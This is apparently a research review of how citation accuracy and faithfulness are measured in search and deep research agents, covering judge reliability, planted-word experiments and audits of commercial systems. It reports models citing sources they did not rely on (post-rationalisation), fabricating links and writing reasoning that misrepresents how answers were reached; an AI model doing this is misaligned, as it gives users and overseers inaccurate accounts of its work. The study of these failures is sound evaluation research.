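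Leung and colleagues tested eight newer judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs of claims and web pages. They had added errors to about 60% of the claims. In one, the Taylor series was described as a finite sum, with a citation to a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite. The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error.

The eight judges were worse at recognising correct citations. The best judge wrongly rejected 18% of the supported claims and the worst rejected 47%. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. These rates are imprecise because only about 115 claims were supported, all from one artificial report. Six models, including two of the judges, proposed the correct labels before a person reviewed them.

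GPT-4o was more lenient than the TREC assessors, but the judges in this test were often too strict, so a single correction won't work for every judge and dataset.

### Whether a judge repeats its verdicts

Akarsu and Özdemir also tested how stable a judge's verdicts are. GPT-5.4 judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, which is a looser test than checking each citation. They then replaced the embedder, the model that turns text into vectors for searching, and ran everything again. They reported that GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 41% of 300 items when only the embedder changed.

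That makes the judge sound less reliable than the experiment shows. Akarsu and colleagues later reported that the new embedder had changed the retrieved passages and answers in 94% of cases, so GPT-5.4 was mostly judging different material, and some of the new verdicts may have been correct. When they gave it identical material twice on the same day, it changed 12% of its verdicts.

Time had a larger effect. When the judges scored identical material again eleven weeks later, GPT-5.4 changed 44% of its verdicts. GPT-4.1 changed about half, so its agreement with its earlier verdicts was no better than chance, and the share of answers it accepted rose by 41 percentage points. Both judges had fixed version names, so specifying a dated model did not keep the verdicts stable. A team that scores short searches in one month and long searches in another could mistake a change in the judge for a change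 in the citations.

Claims from the same report are also not independent, because one unreadable page can affect several of them. This kind of grouping can change which results are significant. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared retrieval methods on 400 questions. Four differences were significant in a simple test, but only one remained significant after the analysis allowed for related items.

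### Errors that grow with the number of sources

A judge can be inaccurate and still detect a real decline. Let a be the true share of supported claims, r the share of supported claims the judge wrongly rejects, and f the share of unsupported claims it wrongly accepts. Then:

measured score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

If r and f stay the same, the measured fall in a is smaller than the true fall. With r = 0.14 and f = 0.16, a true fall from 80% to 60% is measured as a fall of 14 points. The scores can show a decline where none exists only if the judge's error rates differ between long and short searches.

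Longer evidence could have that effect. ALCE joins all the passages that a sentence cites, and research agents cite whole pages, so the judge may have to find one relevant line in a long text. Li and colleagues found lower accuracy on datasets with longer evidence. The direction of the errors depended on the judge. The table shows each type of error as a share of all test items, half of which were supported. In these results, GPT-4 gave its verdicts without reasoning first.

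| Evidence | Judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter (AttributedQA) | TRUE | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Longer (Stanford-GenSearch) | TRUE | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Shorter (AttributedQA) | GPT-4 | 15.7% | 3.0% |
| Longer (Stanford-GenSearch) | GPT-4 | 33.2% | 3.5% |

If 80% of an agent's claims were supported in both short and long searches, and these error rates applied, the measured score would fall from 72% for short searches to 62% for long ones with TRUE as the judge, but rise from 81% to 88% with GPT-4. This is only an illustration, because the two datasets differ in more than length, but it shows that longer evidence can make long searches look better or worse.

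Truncation is more likely to lower scores, because removing text usually removes evidence. If agents reach longer documents, such as reports and PDFs, later in a search, truncation would make long searches look worse.

Claims that need several sources are at greater risk of being misjudged. If 5% of pages fail to load properly, and the failures are independent, the judge has a 95% chance of seeing all the evidence for a claim that needs one page, but an 86% chance for a claim that needs three. Judging each page separately also penalises claims that need several pages, as the scores for long reports showed. Joining the pages avoids that problem but gives the judge more to read, and Thakur and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o did better with one passage at a time.

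Sources can also contradict each other, which becomes more likely as a claim cites more of them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines cases in which the evidence was mixed and the instructions allowed a neutral verdict, but judges ruled for or against the claim anyway. Most of the judges usually listed the opposing evidence just before ruling against it.

Whether a trend appears can depend on the judge. Akarsu and colleagues compared questions about a single requirement with questions that required following three or more links. For GraphRAG, GPT-5.4 accepted 74% of answers to the first kind and 40% to the second, while GPT-4.1 accepted 78% and 33%. On a new sample eleven weeks later, GPT-5.4's acceptance rate still fell steeply between the two kinds, from 71% to 20%, but GPT-4.1 accepted at least 93% of all answers and its scores no longer showed the trend.

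Researchers can check whether the judge becomes stricter as the number of sources grows by having people label a sample of claims from both short and long searches, then calculating r and f separately for each group. A single agreement figure for the whole dataset would not reveal this change.

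## Whether the model used the source it cites

A judge can tell whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the model took the claim from that source. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns a page that gives it as Berlin. The model might take the answer from the page, or it might produce "Berlin" from its parameters and then cite the page because it agrees. The sentence and citation would be identical either way, and would get full marks for recall and precision.

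This example comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They distinguish citation correctness, where the cited source supports the claim, from citation faithfulness, where the model relied on that source to produce the claim. They call answering from memory and then finding a source to fit "post-rationalisation". Their formal definition also requires a faithful citation to be correct, but it is useful to separate the two properties because a model can rely on a page and still misreport it.

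The terms aren't standard. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for instance, calls a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, which this report calls correctness.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. For each question, the model received five short Wikipedia passages. It attached citations to pieces of text typically about four tokens long.

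One question was who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two. The researchers took citations like this added one as evidence of post-rationalisation, since the passage contained the name but didn't say that Weathers played Creed.

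They repeated this with three kinds of passage, leaving out the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original statement did not reappear.

| Passage that received the words | Reruns counted | Reruns citing that passage for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Rated relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

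The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of doctored passages that Command R+ cited in one condition. The experiment didn't measure how often citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. It also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have taken "Carl Weathers" from passage 1 and then cited every passage that contained the name.

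The researchers also checked whether the doctored passages could have been real sources. When Command R+ saw only the doctored passage, it reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it saw passages it had originally cited. Most doctored passages were therefore poor sources, but the model's wording was also unstable, since it usually failed to reproduce the statement even from passages it had originally cited.

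Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a doctored passage only in place of the original source. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead.

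This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3% on a set of web texts. These rates are far below 57%, although the model, the citation format and the scoring all differed. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

They then tested three search agents, which other groups had trained from the same model to search over several turns, with rewards for correct answers. The agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and one slightly more often. But every agent received the same five passages and could not search, so the test doesn't show how searching itself affects citations.

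In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activations from one run into the other. For a question about the capital of Uganda, changing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer mattered less than they had expected. This suggests that the model cited partly by matching names, in a process that ran alongside the one producing the answer.

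### Altering or removing a source

If a model relied on a source, changing the source should change the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a date or number with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. When they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967, so it had used the passages. When they changed a date for the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages, so that answer came from memory.

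Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. The rate tended to rise with size among the Qwen models. The four larger models still gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory.

The measured rate depends on how the passages are changed. In an early version of the test, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, which left some of the true values visible and roughly doubled the rates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate also rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when dates moved by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved by more than a century. The test therefore partly measures a model's reasonable refusal to accept an implausible date.

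Qwen2.5-7B did not rely more on memory when it had more passages. The rate was 9.1% with one passage and 7.7% with ten, a difference well within chance. This is mild evidence that more sources don't make models fall back on what they already know, though ten short passages are few for a deep research agent.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers could not identify the claims the model made from memory. They argue that this is inevitable because a post-rationalised citation does support its claim. That is true in ordinary use, but the cited passages in their test contradicted those claims, so the classifiers also made a judging error by missing the altered numbers.

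Another approach is to remove sources. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the context into sentences and delete a random half or so of them. They then measure how likely the model is to write the same statement from what remains. After repeating this, usually 32 times, they fit a simple formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original statement, and v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i estimates how much sentence i contributed. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences accounted for most of the response.

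ContextCite can identify a page that the model misread. A check for support would miss that page because nothing in the context supports the resulting claim. ContextCite's main drawback is that it needs 32 extra runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes sources one at a time with less computation, partly by using a smaller model to narrow down the candidates. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the model's predictions shift when a sentence is missing, without fitting a formula as ContextCite does.

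### When several sources say the same thing

Removal tests work poorly when sources repeat each other. Suppose several sentences state the same fact, the model can answer from any one of them, and it doesn't know the fact from training. Removing one sentence changes nothing, so a test that removes them one at a time gives each a score of zero.

ContextCite does better with two copies because it sometimes removes both. But it removes each sentence with probability 1/2, and the answer changes only if all k copies are removed together. In this simplified case, each copy's expected weight is (1/2)^(k−1) of what a sole source would get, which is half for two copies and 1/512 for ten. With ten copies, there is only about a 3% chance that any of the 32 runs removes them all, so ContextCite would usually find that none of them mattered.

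The model's memory acts as another copy of the information in the passages. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, the method did no better than chance at identifying whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages.

A model's own text can also hide its use of a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Removing the source may not affect the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. This problem should be much worse for a research agent, whose context contains both the pages it found and its notes on them. If a tester deletes a page but leaves the notes, the answer may not change even though it came only from that page.

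Altering every copy, including those in the notes, would avoid this. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) uses invented facts, so the model can't answer from memory. Both methods can show that an answer came from the retrieved material, but if several pages contain the fact, neither can show which page the model used.

### Faithfulness inside a multi-turn search

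Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, a journal paper, examine agents that alternate between reasoning and searching before giving a short answer. They score three links in that process:

- **Think–search.** Does each query follow from the reasoning just before it?
- **Information–think.** Does the reasoning after a search make proper use of the results?
- **Think–answer.** Does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer?

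They trained an agent to do better on these links, starting from the method behind Search-R1, an existing search agent. Search-R1 learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The new method, VERITAS, adds two small terms:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × information–think + 0.02 × think–answer

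The information–think term comes from a smaller model trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. The extra terms stay at zero until after the first pass through the training data. Applying the information–think reward from the start raised that score but lowered accuracy, apparently because the agent explored fewer ways of answering.

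The table gives averages over seven question-answering datasets. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

| Agent | Accuracy | Think–search | Information–think | Think–answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.846 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with a reward for correct format | 0.436 | 0.764 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| VERITAS | 0.445 | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The model that supplied the information–think reward also scored the results, so some of the information–think gain may reflect what this particular judge accepts. The think–answer gain is more convincing because it is measured by a simple check for the answer's text in the reasoning, and the think–answer score rose almost as much when training rewarded only information–think.

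The middle row shows that an agent can stay accurate while its written reasoning gets much worse. This agent often made its next query without discussing the results of the last one. In one case it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then immediately gave the correct answer, Wilhelm Röntgen.

But that doesn't show that it ignored its sources. The name could have come from memory or from a page the agent read but didn't mention. Xu, Wu and colleagues compare pieces of text with each other and don't remove or alter any sources, so their scores measure whether the written record is consistent with itself. The answers also have no citations, so the study can't show whether citation recall or precision changed.

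### Whether lower citation scores mean less reliance

A citation can be incorrect even when the model relied on the source it cites. Suppose a page dates an album to 1968, and the model, working from that page, writes 1986. The citation is incorrect because the page doesn't support that date.

A model can also use the retrieved material but cite the wrong part of it. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 86% to 99.5% of claims taken from the passages cited one that contained the relevant value. For the rest, the citation did not lead to the material the model had used. The argument about long searches predicts this kind of error, in which the model does not fall back on memory.

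An agent can write a claim from memory, then search again and find a page that agrees. Citing that page raises both recall and precision, although the page had no influence on the claim. Longer searches could therefore improve citation scores while making the citations a worse guide to where the text came from.

One reply is that this shouldn't matter to readers, because if the page supports the claim, they can check it however the model came to cite it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this kind of support does not depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had written it. People also write things they already know and look up a reference afterwards.

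This reply is largely right for a reader checking a single fact, but it is weaker when the sources disagree. A model that starts from its own answer and then looks for a source to support it may pass over pages that contradict it. A reader who follows the citation will then find support for the claim without learning of the conflict. Wallat and colleagues add that readers may trust a claim because they trust the cited source, and suggest that models label claims that come from memory.

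Developers also need to know whether the model took a claim from a page other than the one it cited or from memory. Better record-keeping could fix the citation in the first case but not in the second, where there was no source to record.

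## How citation accuracy changes with the number of searches

None of the experiments on faithfulness varied how long a model searched. If the argument about long searches is right, a smaller share of a model's citations should be accurate when it runs more searches on the same questions. Onweller and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 and found a steep fall in accuracy. However, they did not hold several other factors constant, and some comparisons of shorter and longer searches show the opposite.

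### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test varies the number of searches, keeps the question, the model and the judge the same, and controls for the length of the report.

Suppose an agent runs a few searches and writes 10 claims, of which 9 are supported. With more searches, it writes the same 10 claims and adds 30 on finer points, of which 18 are supported. Its accuracy drops from 90% to about 68% (27 of 40) because the added claims were harder to support. A tester could avoid this effect by asking for reports of a set length, or by scoring only the claims that appear in both the short-search and the long-search report.

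Citation accuracy also depends on how much text the model sees from each source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, which tested a small agent with 4 billion parameters, showing the model more of each retrieved source raised the share of cited claims with support from 0.45 to 0.58. When the agent started with the correct sources, the share rose from 0.37 to 0.58. A system with limited context might show the model less of each page as it retrieves more pages. Its citation accuracy could then fall even if it never confused one page with another.

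### From 2 tool calls to 150

Onweller and colleagues capped the number of tool calls a research agent could make, which correspond roughly to search turns, and raised the cap in seven steps from 2 to 150. They ran the agent with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026.

Software split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with the pages it cited. Each pair then went through three checks: whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim's facts. A language-model judge did the second and third checks. A claim failed the third check if the page contradicted it or lacked the information, or if the judge was uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate the judge.

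| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page on topic | GPT-5.4: claim supported | Opus 4.6: page on topic | Opus 4.6: claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

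The share of supported claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus 4.6. At every setting, at least 92% of links opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so a reader who glanced at a cited page would rarely have noticed that it lacked the specific fact.

Citation accuracy for Opus 4.6 fell until the limit reached 50 calls, then barely changed. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. If the agent had gradually lost track of its sources as they accumulated, accuracy should have fallen more over the tenfold increase from 10 to 100.

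This score is closer to citation precision than to citation recall. It counts pairs of a claim and a cited page, so a sentence that the software cannot match to any citation isn't counted. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether longer searches left more claims without a source. The score also treats each cited page separately, which penalises claims that need two pages to support them.

### Doubts about the 42-point fall

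The paper does not report the number of pairs checked at each setting, but the percentages imply a minimum. At 2 calls, 78.6% for GPT-5.4 requires at least 14 pairs (11 out of 14), and 80.0% for Opus 4.6 requires at least 5 (4 out of 5). At 150 calls, the minimum is 120 pairs for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Opus 4.6.

If the samples were that small, chance could easily explain Opus 4.6's whole decline, from 4 out of 5 to 11 out of 19. GPT-5.4's decline, from 11 out of 14 to 20 out of 120, would still be too large to be due to chance if the pairs were independent. But the 14 pairs could all come from one or two reports, where a single well-chosen page might support most of the claims.

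Those counts would also mean that both models wrote more supported claims after searching longer, along with many more unsupported ones. GPT-5.4's steepest drop may have come when its output grew most. Its figures for 10 calls require at least 98 pairs, which is at least seven times as many as at 2 calls if it really had only 14 there and the questions were the same. Onweller and colleagues did not control the length of the reports, so the models may have behaved like the hypothetical agent with 10 easy claims and 30 harder ones.

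Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% in the paper's main comparison of 14 models, lower than at any of the seven limits in this experiment. Something other than the limit, perhaps the choice of questions, can evidently change its score by several points, which is another reason for caution.

The way the software matches citations could also contribute. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage, which is reasonable when a writer puts one citation at the end of a paragraph. But a paragraph might open with a general remark, continue with the model's own comparison, and close with a cited figure. The software would test all three sentences against the same page, and the first two would probably fail. If longer reports have more sentences per citation, this alone will lower their scores.

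The researchers also don't say whether the judge received full pages for the support check. For the topic check, they cut pages to their first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. If they did the same for the support check, that might help explain why so many pages passed the topic check but failed the support check, since the opening of a page usually shows its subject but not all its details.

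The result for GPT-5.4 is still the most direct evidence that citation precision falls in long searches, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, but their data would look much the same if the agent had kept perfect track of its sources and attempted harder claims.

### Quick search and deep research from the same company

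Several companies offer both a quick search mode and a deep research mode, which allows a rougher comparison. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked whether cited links had ever existed, using answers that Du and colleagues collected in 2025 for DeepResearch Bench.

They first tried to open each link. If it failed, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If they found one, the link had probably led to a real page that later disappeared. If not, they classed the link as fabricated.

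Overall, two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. The agents' separate results do not support the argument, although the combined figure appears to.

| System | Links checked | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% |
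| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% |

Gemini's agent gave 113 links per query and supplied 73% of all the deep research links, so it largely determines the combined figure. OpenAI's agent also gave far more links per query (41) than the search models, but it fabricated a smaller share of them than six of those eight models did.

Google's deep research mode was nearly three times as likely to fabricate a link as the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's deep research, by contrast, fabricated links less often than all four of the company's search models, whose rates ran from 5.4% to 8.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini's agent may have combined parts of real addresses into new ones over many steps, and that OpenAI's may have cited only pages it had visited. They could not check either explanation without access to the systems.

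The method counts a link as fabricated if the real page disappeared before the archive saved it. This bias could affect deep research agents in particular, because an agent that cites obscure pages will run into it more often. The test also doesn't check whether a working link supports the claim, so a system could score perfectly and still have poor citation precision.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5 that does measure support. It put 303 questions to search products and deep research agents. About half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results describe the products as they were on 27 August 2025.

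| System | Sources listed per answer | Statements per answer | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 34.9 | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 141.6 | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 52.7 | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 36.7 | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 30.1 | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 23.9 | 50.3% |

GPT-5's deep research mode cited sources far more accurately than its search mode, even though it wrote four times as many statements. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument, and it shows that a longer report isn't necessarily worse sourced. Across the deep research agents, citation accuracy has no obvious relationship with the number of sources. YouChat listed about 16 times as many sources as Copilot, and its citations were more accurate.

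However, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not see how many searches each of these finished products ran. OpenAI may have given its deep research mode better instructions for citing, or trained it differently. GPT-5 was also the default judge, so it may have assessed its own answers. Its verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with human labels on 100 examples. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in the text.

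### Searching until the evidence is good enough

*L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, though over a much smaller range of searches. In this system for legal questions, one agent searches the web, a second decides whether the results are sufficient, and a third writes a short cited answer. If the results are insufficient, the second agent proposes a better query and the search runs again, up to three times in total.

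They compared this loop with a single search on 100 multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from early 2026, wrote the answers in both cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the citations. The score was citation F1 under the strict claim-level rule, with uncited claims counting against recall. F1 was 0.131 with one search and 0.254 with the loop, which averaged 2.66 searches. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.056 to 0.191.

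The table shows what happened to the claims. The third column is for a version of the system that also repairs broken links.

| Result for each claim | One search | Search loop | Loop with link repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 10.9% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Partly supported | 2.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Unsupported | 51.4% | 54.1% | 36.5% |
| Link missing or dead | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| No citation | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.6% |
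| Number of claims | 589 | 621 | 576 |

The loop more than doubled the share of supported claims, mostly by reducing the number with no citation. The share of claims with a citation that failed to support them did not fall. Among cited claims, precision rose from 16.5% to 27.3%, but nearly three quarters still lacked full support.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of the experiment with 150 tool calls, because the answers contained about the same number of claims in both conditions. But the loop adds a check on the evidence as well as more searches, so the check may explain the improvement. The loop also read the contents of its top three pages, and it isn't clear that the single search gave the model as much text. Finally, a comparison of one search with two or three is weak evidence of what happens at 50 or 100.

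On a second set of 50 questions about recent changes in the law, the loop made no clear difference. F1 was 0.747 with one search and 0.722 with the loop, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. One question asks for the 2025 standard tax deduction for a single person. One search can usually find an official page with a figure like that, so the loop has little to improve.

The same model's F1 on those 50 questions was far lower, at 0.223, when it used OpenAI's built-in web search. Most of its links worked, but the pages did not support the claims. How the system passed evidence to the model mattered much more here than one or two extra searches.

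The link-repair version checks the first draft and looks for a new source for each citation with a dead or missing link. It reduced the share of these links from 2.4% to 0.9%, but there were few to repair. F1 rose to 0.287, but the confidence interval for the gain (−0.048 to 0.113) includes zero. The system deleted citations it could not replace, so the share of uncited claims went back up to 36.6%. Precision improved to 37.0%, while recall stayed at about 23%.

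Yuan and Wang also had a person label 65 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement between the person and the judge, corrected for chance, was 0.46 (1 is perfect), below the minimum of 0.55 they had set in advance. Much of the disagreement was about which links worked. Of 20 pages that had loaded for the judge, 15 failed to load for the person. Yuan and Wang therefore rely on the differences between systems and make no claim about the absolute levels.

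Extra turns for checking also helped in a second experiment by Rao and colleagues. They gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, a tool that tests whether a link works, and let the models correct their answers. The share of links confirmed dead fell from between 4.9% and 16.0%, depending on the model, to below 1% for all three. Claude went through about four rounds of correction per answer. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

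The number of turns is therefore a crude measure of what an agent does. Ten turns spent collecting new pages and ten spent checking a draft against pages already found could easily have opposite effects on citation accuracy, but a limit on tool calls restricts both equally.

### Searches that wander

A long search may also stray further from the original question than a short one. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues made agents stray by giving them vaguer questions. In one question, about the risk of a type of brain haemorrhage, they replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". In others, they removed a time period, a place or the user's stated preferences.

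With the vaguest questions, the agents switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their queries less. More of the documents they retrieved at each step were new. If more varied sources made it harder to cite the right one for each claim, citation precision should have dropped.

Citation precision did not change by a statistically significant amount. It rose by 0.45 percentage points for DR Tulu and fell by 2.14 percentage points for GPT-5.4 with the same search tools. However, the answers covered less of what the user had originally wanted to know, so the agents were apparently answering a somewhat different question.

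Wen and colleagues do not give confidence intervals for these changes, so a modest decline remains possible. They also changed the questions and let the agents decide how much to search. The result counts against the idea that variety in the sources is enough to make citations less accurate, but it can't show how more searches would affect accuracy.

### Two measurements of Google's AI Overviews

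Scores from different studies are a poor guide to how search length affects citation accuracy, as two audits of Google's AI Overviews illustrate. AI Overviews are generated summaries with links to sources, which Google places above its search results.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using queries that were trending at the time. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. By this check, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the sources conflicted with each other on 1.4%. In one example, the overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited text, the spacecraft would loop around it without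 entering orbit.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers didn't collect social media posts. If those posts supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would be about 5.3%.

The test was also lenient, because it compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited, wherever the links appeared. A claim taken from one cited page but linked to another still passed, so this score would miss the mix-ups that long searches are supposed to cause.

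Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, looked at AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. They used a classifier called HallOumi to compare each statement with its cited pages, and found that 47.1% of statements were supported. HallOumi was stricter than the people who checked a sample. After correcting for this, they estimated 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

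Another 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. Citation recall is roughly 40% if these count as failures and statements whose cited pages would not load are left out.

One audit found that 11% of claims were unsupported, and the other found that about 43% of cited statements were. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions, which averaged 44 words, and the different judge as reasons for the difference. Support fell somewhat as the questions became more complex, from 52.2% to 46.3% before correction. The subject alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since health had the lowest unsupported rate of any topic in the earlier audit (5.2%, from only 74 overviews).

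Neither team could see how many searches Google's system ran. But the overviews cited about the same number of pages in both audits (a median of 8 in the first and an average of 8.5 in the second), so the number of cited sources cannot explain the gap.

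## Choosing the right source among many

Onweller and colleagues point to information overload to explain why citations were less accurate in longer searches. Each search turn adds passages to the context, so the model has to pick the right identifier from a larger set of passages, many of which resemble each other.

Suppose an agent is writing about a train derailment. Its first search finds a same-day news story reporting 14 injuries, its fourth finds a newspaper article from the next day reporting 23, and its ninth finds the investigators' final report, which gives 31. The agent writes that the derailment injured 31 people but cites the newspaper article, which doesn't support the claim because it gives 23. If all three pages had given 31, the agent could have cited any of them, so similar pages cause trouble mainly when they differ in a detail.

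The wrong source can also end up in an answer because the search never found the right one. *ATTRICITE* (2026), which trains a small model to identify the paper that a passage cites, calls this a retrieval failure. If the search finds the right paper but the model picks another, that is a selection failure. The share of correct citations is then a product:

accuracy = retrieval recall × selection accuracy

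Retrieval recall is the share of cases in which the search finds the right paper, and selection accuracy is the share of those cases in which the model chooses it. Citation accuracy is the product of the two. Suppose a longer search raises retrieval recall from 0.60 to 0.85, but the larger set of papers lowers selection accuracy from 0.90 to 0.75. Citation accuracy still rises, from 0.54 to about 0.64. A longer search lowers citation accuracy only if the loss in selection accuracy outweighs the gain in retrieval recall.

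### How the pile grows

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, analysed 26,482 recorded runs of Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open research agent. Each search returned ten documents, of which an average of 7.6 were new on the second search, 6.6 on the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward. The same pages kept coming back because the agent's queries stayed close in meaning to its earlier ones. Of the documents the agent opened, 54.9% appeared again in a later search, and 44.3% of those reappearances were at the top of the list.

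The number of different sources therefore grows more slowly than the number of searches. An exact repeat takes up room in the context but should do little other harm, because it supports the same claims as the first copy. In a system like DR Tulu, which gives every batch of results a new code, one page could have two identifiers, and citing either would be correct.

Old results can still matter many turns later. In a second set of runs, Chen, Wang and colleagues filled each results list with unseen documents and showed the repeats separately. In about 27% of the cases where the agent opened a useful page, an earlier search had already returned it.

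The new material also gets less useful. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used invented future events involving real people and companies, so that no model could know the answers from training. A language model acted as the search engine and returned four news snippets per query. If the query asked for a fact needed for the answer, at least one snippet contained it. Otherwise, the agent received only related background.

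GPT-5's first search found a needed fact about 32% of the time. Over longer runs, its average hit rate settled at 22% to 24%. For MiniMax-m2.1, an open model, the average fell from 23% to 13% over 28 searches. At a rate of 23%, ten searches would add 40 snippets to the context, but only two or three of the searches would find a needed fact.

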